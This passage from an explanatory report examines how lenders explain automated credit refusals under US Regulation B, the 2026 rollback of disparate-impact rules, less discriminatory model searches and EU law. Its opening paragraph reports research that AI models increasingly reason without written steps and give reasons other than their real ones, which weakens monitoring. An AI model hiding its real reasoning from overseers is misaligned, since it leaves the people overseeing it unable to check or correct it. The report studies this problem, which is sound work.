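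Inspecting a model's weights may become more important because written reasoning is becoming less reliable as evidence. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a December report from the British government's AI Security Institute, found that several properties that monitoring depends on are weakening in the newest models. The technical paper behind it, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the researchers had expected. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives one of the figures. Without writing down any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about six minutes for earlier models. OpenAI researchers, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*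 (2026), also expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

These studies are about monitoring AI agents that carry out long tasks. The change matters less for loans, because a decision on Ruth's five answers never needed even six minutes of reasoning, let alone 40. When Turpin and colleagues ran their tests in 2023, models could already make such decisions without writing out their real reasons. The newer results mean that the same problem is spreading to harder decisions, such as reviewing a long medical or criminal file.

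### Whether anybody can find the reason

Bostrom and Yudkowsky's claim that the reason might be impossible to find was always too pessimistic for a network with 50 yes-or-no features. Testing every change to one or two features of a refused application takes only 1,275 runs and shows which changes would have got the applicant the loan. Language models have far too many possible changes to test them all, but researchers have used automated searches and internal edits to find influences that the models' own reasoning left out.

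Their claim is easier to defend if it means that nobody can be sure they have found everything. A search can miss a combination its designers did not think of, and an internal edit can miss information stored in another form.

Some of the difficulty remains even when a model is easy to read. Ruth's scorecard is completely readable, yet any of four different changes would have got her the loan, and nothing in the arithmetic makes one of them the real reason. In the mortgage story, the bank's experts could now probably discover that the network relied on old addresses. But to learn whether those addresses predicted default for any reason other than race, they would need repayment records that included each borrower's race, which the bank may not have kept.

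## What lenders must disclose and what applicants can challenge

American law gives applicants who are refused credit a right to reasons, whatever kind of model the lender uses. Congress added this right to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 when it extended the Act to race and age in 1976. Under Regulation B, the federal rule that implements the Act, a lender generally has 30 days to answer a completed application. If it refuses, it must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. It can't simply say that she failed to reach the qualifying score.

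### From a score to a refusal notice

Ruth's bank has to turn her 55 points into a few phrases. The official commentary on Regulation B accepts more than one method. The bank may compare her points for each feature with the average among applicants who scored at or just above the cut-off, or with the average among all applicants. Suppose the averages look like this:

| Feature | Ruth | Average at or just above the cut-off | Average of all applicants |
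|---|---|---|---|
| Time in current job | 10 | 12 | 13 |
| Time at current address | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Housing | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Monthly income | 15 | 16 | 19 |
| Late payments | 30 | 20 | 23 |

Ruth's largest shortfall is the eight points for her address under the first method and the ten points for housing under the second. The bank may lawfully list either first on her notice. According to the commentary, it need not say how or why a feature counted against her, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that one year was too short. Listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help an applicant, according to the same commentary.

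If the bank uses a neural network, there are no points to compare, so the bank will probably use feature attribution to choose the reasons. Suppose 20 weak clues to a Blue applicant's group again add 0.4 percentage points each to his predicted risk, or eight in total, while his short credit history adds three. If the average risk is 8 percent, his is 19 percent, and the bank refuses him because its limit is 12 percent. Its software ranks credit history first among the features and prints "insufficient credit history".

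No single feature counted for more, so in that sense the notice is accurate. But if the contributions add up, a longer credit history would have lowered his predicted risk only to 16 percent, and the bank would still have refused him. Without the 20 clues, his predicted risk would have been 11 percent and the bank would have approved the loan. Regulation B's commentary forbids a lender to leave out a principal reason, but no single clue looks like a principal reason.

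Like income, credit history can be a partial proxy for group membership. The lender would give "insufficient credit history" as the reason on the notice whether group membership accounted for all, some or none of the added risk. An applicant would need the lender's repayment records to tell which was true, and the law doesn't entitle applicants to see them.

### The circulars on complex models

The CFPB (2022) said in a circular to the agencies and officials who enforce the law that a model's complexity does not excuse a lender from giving specific reasons. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Circular 2022-03* (2022) explains that this applied even if the lender itself could not accurately identify the reasons.

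In a second circular, the CFPB (2023) said that a lender could not pick reasons from the checklist in Regulation B's sample form when none of them was accurate or specific enough. If a lender used a model and refused someone because of his profession, for example, a notice citing "insufficient projected income" would probably break the law, even if the lender used profession to predict future income. On this reading, a bank that relied on shopping habits and the type of phone an applicant owned could not describe them as credit history.

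The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its list *Withdrawn Guidance*. The duty remains because the circulars only interpreted Regulation B. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, confirms in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) that later changes to the regulation did not alter the section on refusal notices. That section contains no exception for opaque models. Applicants can still argue that a vague reason is unlawful, but they can no longer cite the agency in support.

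### The rule against effects claims

On April 22, 2026, the CFPB published the rule that removed the effects test from Regulation B, effective July 21. Under the new commentary, a neutral criterion is illegal only if it serves as a proxy "designed or applied with the intention" of helping or hurting people because of a protected attribute.

The legal dispute is over whether the Act covers disparate impact when it forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" race, sex and the other attributes. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that an antidiscrimination law covers disparate impact if its text refers to the consequences of actions as well as to motives, and if that reading fits the law's purpose. The Court found such text in the Fair Housing Act, which makes it illegal to refuse to sell or rent a home, or "otherwise make unavailable" a home, because of race. The CFPB finds no such text in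 the credit act. It notes that the Federal Reserve relied only on committee reports from Congress when it wrote the effects test into Regulation B in 1977. It also argues that the credit act's exceptions, such as the one that lets a sound scoring system use age, excuse only what would otherwise be disparate treatment.

A constitutional concern underlies the textual argument. A lender that can be sued over unequal results has a reason to track those results by race and adjust its policies until the results look acceptable. The Bureau thinks this may push lenders into racial balancing that the Constitution forbids.

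Opponents answer that the Supreme Court had used the phrase "on the basis of" in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the 1971 employment case that established disparate impact, and that Congress wrote the credit act with that case in mind. A 1976 Senate report cites the case and says that courts may look at "the effects of a creditor's practices". Opponents also argue that if every violation had to be intentional, it would be odd for the section on punitive damages to tell courts to consider how far a violation was intentional. The Bureau replies that intent comes in degrees, from recklessness to deliberate malice.

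The opponents' best argument comes from the Fair Housing Act's separate section on home loans and other property transactions. That section forbids lenders to "discriminate against any person" because of race and has no phrase about consequences, yet the Supreme Court held in the same 2015 case that it covers disparate impact. The Bureau attributes this to the surrounding text, including an exemption for appraisers who consider neutral factors, which would be pointless if neutral factors could never be illegal. The credit act has no such exemption. A court could accept that distinction, but it would then have to read nearly the same words as allowing a claim based on effects against a mortgage lender but not against a car lender.

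Earlier court decisions do little to settle whether the credit act covers disparate impact. By the Bureau's count, two federal appeals courts have found that it does, without analyzing the act's text, and two others have assumed so without deciding. Since 2024, courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, so a judge could reject the Bureau's interpretation.

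Plaintiffs in two lawsuits have asked judges to do that. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organizations sued in Washington on May 27, 2026. Two of them, BLDS and SolasAI, earn part of their income by testing lenders' models for discrimination. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that the plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and that the parties will keep filing arguments until January 12, 2027. It predicts appeals whatever the result and says the Supreme Court's conservative majority may well side with the Bureau.

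The National Urban League and an association of community developers filed the second suit in Massachusetts on October 29. They object to the loss of the effects test and to two other changes, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), written for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents them. One change narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying, and the other bars for-profit lenders from certain lending programs meant to reduce racial disparities. The rule was still in effect in early December 2026.

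### Where an effects claim is still possible

Other federal agencies have taken the same position. In August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the credit act against car dealers and other nonbank lenders, announced that it would stop bringing disparate-impact claims but would still pursue disparate treatment. The FTC (2026) also agreed to loosen some obligations in earlier settlements with two car-dealer groups and a man formerly associated with a third.

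Someone who is refused a mortgage or home-equity loan can still bring an effects claim under the Fair Housing Act. In January 2026 the housing department proposed repealing its own regulation on such claims, but that would not undo the Supreme Court's ruling. The Act does not cover the $8,000 car loan Ruth wanted, so she would have to rely on state law. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong statutes. New York's financial regulator wrote to remind lenders that a decision with a disparate impact may be illegal there. In May 2026 Maryland added protection against discriminatory effects to its fair housing law.

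State law can be used to challenge a lender's model. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle accusations by the Massachusetts attorney general that it had broken consumer-protection and fair-lending laws. Its model for refinancing decisions had used the default rate among former students of the applicant's college. According to the attorney general, this disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants in both approvals and loan terms, and Earnest had not tested its models for such effects. The state also objected to a rule that automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status, and to inaccurate refusal notices. In the settlement, Earnest agreed to test its models and tighten its internal controls.

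The college default rate describes other people who went to the same college. It may predict repayment, for instance because graduates of some colleges earn less, but a careful borrower can do nothing to improve it. The attorney general could object to it without showing that anyone at Earnest chose it to exclude Black applicants. Because the case ended in a settlement, no court decided whether using the rate was justified.

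### Proving intent when the model is opaque

Under the effects test, a challenger could begin a case without knowing how the lender's model worked. She needed to identify the practice and show that it produced a large gap between groups. The lender then had to justify the practice, and would have to reveal something about the model to do so. Opacity was mainly a problem for the lender, which would struggle to defend a model it could not explain.

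A challenger who has to prove disparate treatment needs to know much more at the start. In Alder, where postcode is a proxy for group, changing an applicant's group on the form would not change any decision. Nobody at the bank chose postcode to keep Blues out; the fitting program gave it weight because postcode predicted default. The challenger therefore has no discriminatory intent to point to, even though the harm to Blues is the same as if someone had planned it.

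In its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* (2026), the FTC argues that disparate-treatment law is enough because judges have long experience of detecting false excuses. That experience would help against a manager who told his staff to find a postcode rule that would exclude Blues, since his emails might reveal his intent. It helps much less with a fitted model, because the bank may be completely sincere when it says the feature predicted default.

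A bank's knowledge of how its model works might affect its liability. Suppose an employee tests the model, finds that postcode works only as a proxy, and tells a manager, who keeps postcode in the model because removing it would cost money. In a 1979 case about government hiring, the Supreme Court held that discriminatory intent means choosing a policy because of its effect on a group, not merely in spite of it. If courts apply the same idea to lenders, the manager's decision may not count as intentional discrimination. The employee's report could still be used against the bank at trial, so a bank that worries only about the federal credit act may prefer not to run the test. Many lenders will test anyway, because they make mortgages or operate in states that allow claims based on effects. One commenter told the Bureau that, for this reason, the change was unlikely to alter banks' compliance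 programs much.

An applicant who sues can ask the court to order the lender to hand over its model, data and emails, but usually only after her complaint survives a motion to dismiss. Until then, she may have only a gap in approval rates and a notice giving "insufficient credit history" as the reason. Industry groups asked the CFPB to declare that statistics alone can never establish disparate treatment. It declined and left the question to the courts, so an extreme gap might still be enough to get a case started.

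The Bureau acknowledged comments that effects claims are especially important for AI models. It answered that such claims may burden developers and so hinder models that could extend credit to more people, and that in any case Congress had set the statute's limits. Lenders have some reason to fear effects claims, because almost any useful feature affects some groups more than others, and the FTC argues that the business-need defense often gives little protection in practice. But that defense could be strengthened without abolishing effects claims.

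### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Under the effects test, it also mattered whether a lender could meet its needs in a less discriminatory way. A lender that uses a fitted model often can. In "Model Multiplicity" (2022), Emily Black, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas observed that many models can be equally accurate for the same task and still treat individuals and groups differently. Accuracy measures only how often a model is wrong, so two equally accurate models can be wrong about different people.

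Suppose a bank has 100 Green and 100 Blue applicants, and 80 in each group would repay. It compares two models:

| | Model A, Greens | Model A, Blues | Model B, Greens | Model B, Blues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay | 75 | 55 | 66 | 64 |
| Approved, would default | 8 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Refused, would have repaid | 5 | 25 | 14 | 16 |
| Refused, would have defaulted | 12 | 18 | 15 | 15 |

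Each model makes 40 mistakes and approves 140 people, ten of whom default. If all the loans are alike, the bank earns the same from both. But Model A approves 57 Blues and 83 Greens, a ratio of 0.69, while Model B approves 69 Blues and 71 Greens, a ratio of 0.97. A bank that stopped searching once it found an accurate model might use A and never learn that B existed.

A builder can search by fitting the model many times with different features, settings and random starting points, then comparing the results on records held back from fitting. She can also add a penalty for gaps between groups, as in the adversarial method Alcarva tried. Either way, she needs to know or estimate each person's group, though the finished model doesn't use that information.

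In "Less Discriminatory Algorithms" (2024), Black, Barocas and three colleagues argued that the law should require lenders, employers and landlords to search for less discriminatory models before they use one. A lender already has the data and is fitting many candidate models, whereas a refused applicant would have to build a rival model for a business whose records she has never seen. A duty to search would also reduce the harm from opacity, because the lender could compare the models' results even if nobody understood how the models worked.

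Lenders have no clear point at which to stop searching for a less discriminatory model, because there is always another candidate to try, and one that looks fairer on old records may not be fairer to new applicants. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas concluded in "What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?" (2025) that no formula can define the duty to search completely, so the legal test has to be whether a search was reasonable. People will also disagree about what counts as equally accurate. The online lender Upstart agreed to let a civil-rights law firm, Relman Colfax, monitor its model. The firm identified an alternative with a smaller gap for Black applicants, but by its final report in 2024 the two had reached an impasse over how much accuracy Upstart should have to give up.

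The Bureau's constitutional concern applies here too, because a bank that prefers Model B for its ratio has considered race. A defender of the search can reply that the bank chose between the models before anyone applied, and that Model B scores every applicant by the same rule, which doesn't use race. The Supreme Court made a similar distinction in 2009. It ruled against a city that had thrown out the results of a firefighters' exam because of their racial pattern, but said that employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair chance. The search also leaves some applicants worse off. In the example, Model B refuses 14 creditworthy Greens, compared with five under Model A. Those 14 had no better claim to a loan than the 25 Blues whom Model A would have refused.

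### The European approach

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which governs the use of personal data, restricts decisions made solely by automated means if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. It allows them only if they are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on explicit consent. It also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

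SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, argued that it made no automated decisions because it only calculated scores and left the lending to banks. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. Otherwise an applicant might get no explanation, because the bank would not know how the score was calculated and the bureau would deny having decided anything. The ruling fits what happened at Ruth's bank, where a score below the cut-off in practice meant refusal.

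In a February 2025 case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court explained what applicants are entitled to know. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she had a right to an understandable explanation of how Dun & Bradstreet had used her data to reach its result. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step in the calculation would be enough. The Court suggested that the firm might tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the firm claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to a court or data-protection authority. That body then weighs the two sides' interests, a kind of review that Eric Loomis did not get for the COMPAS formula in Wisconsin.

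An explanation of this kind would be more useful to Ruth than "length of residence", but the bank could still choose which change to mention, and the explanation would not show whether address was a proxy for race. EU law allows claims of indirect discrimination (its term for disparate impact) over race and sex in access to services such as loans. However, claimants still have to find evidence of the disparity, and many European lenders hold no data on race.

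The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. Builders of these high-risk systems must examine the training data for possible bias, document the system and allow for human oversight. Lenders must assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. Under strict conditions, builders may process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias. Refused applicants will also have a right to an explanation of the system's role in the decision.

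The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the starting date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and in March 2026 the Parliament and the member states' governments backed December 2, 2027 as the new date. Systems already in use by the starting date are covered only if their design later changes significantly, so a lender could keep using an old model for years without meeting the new requirements.
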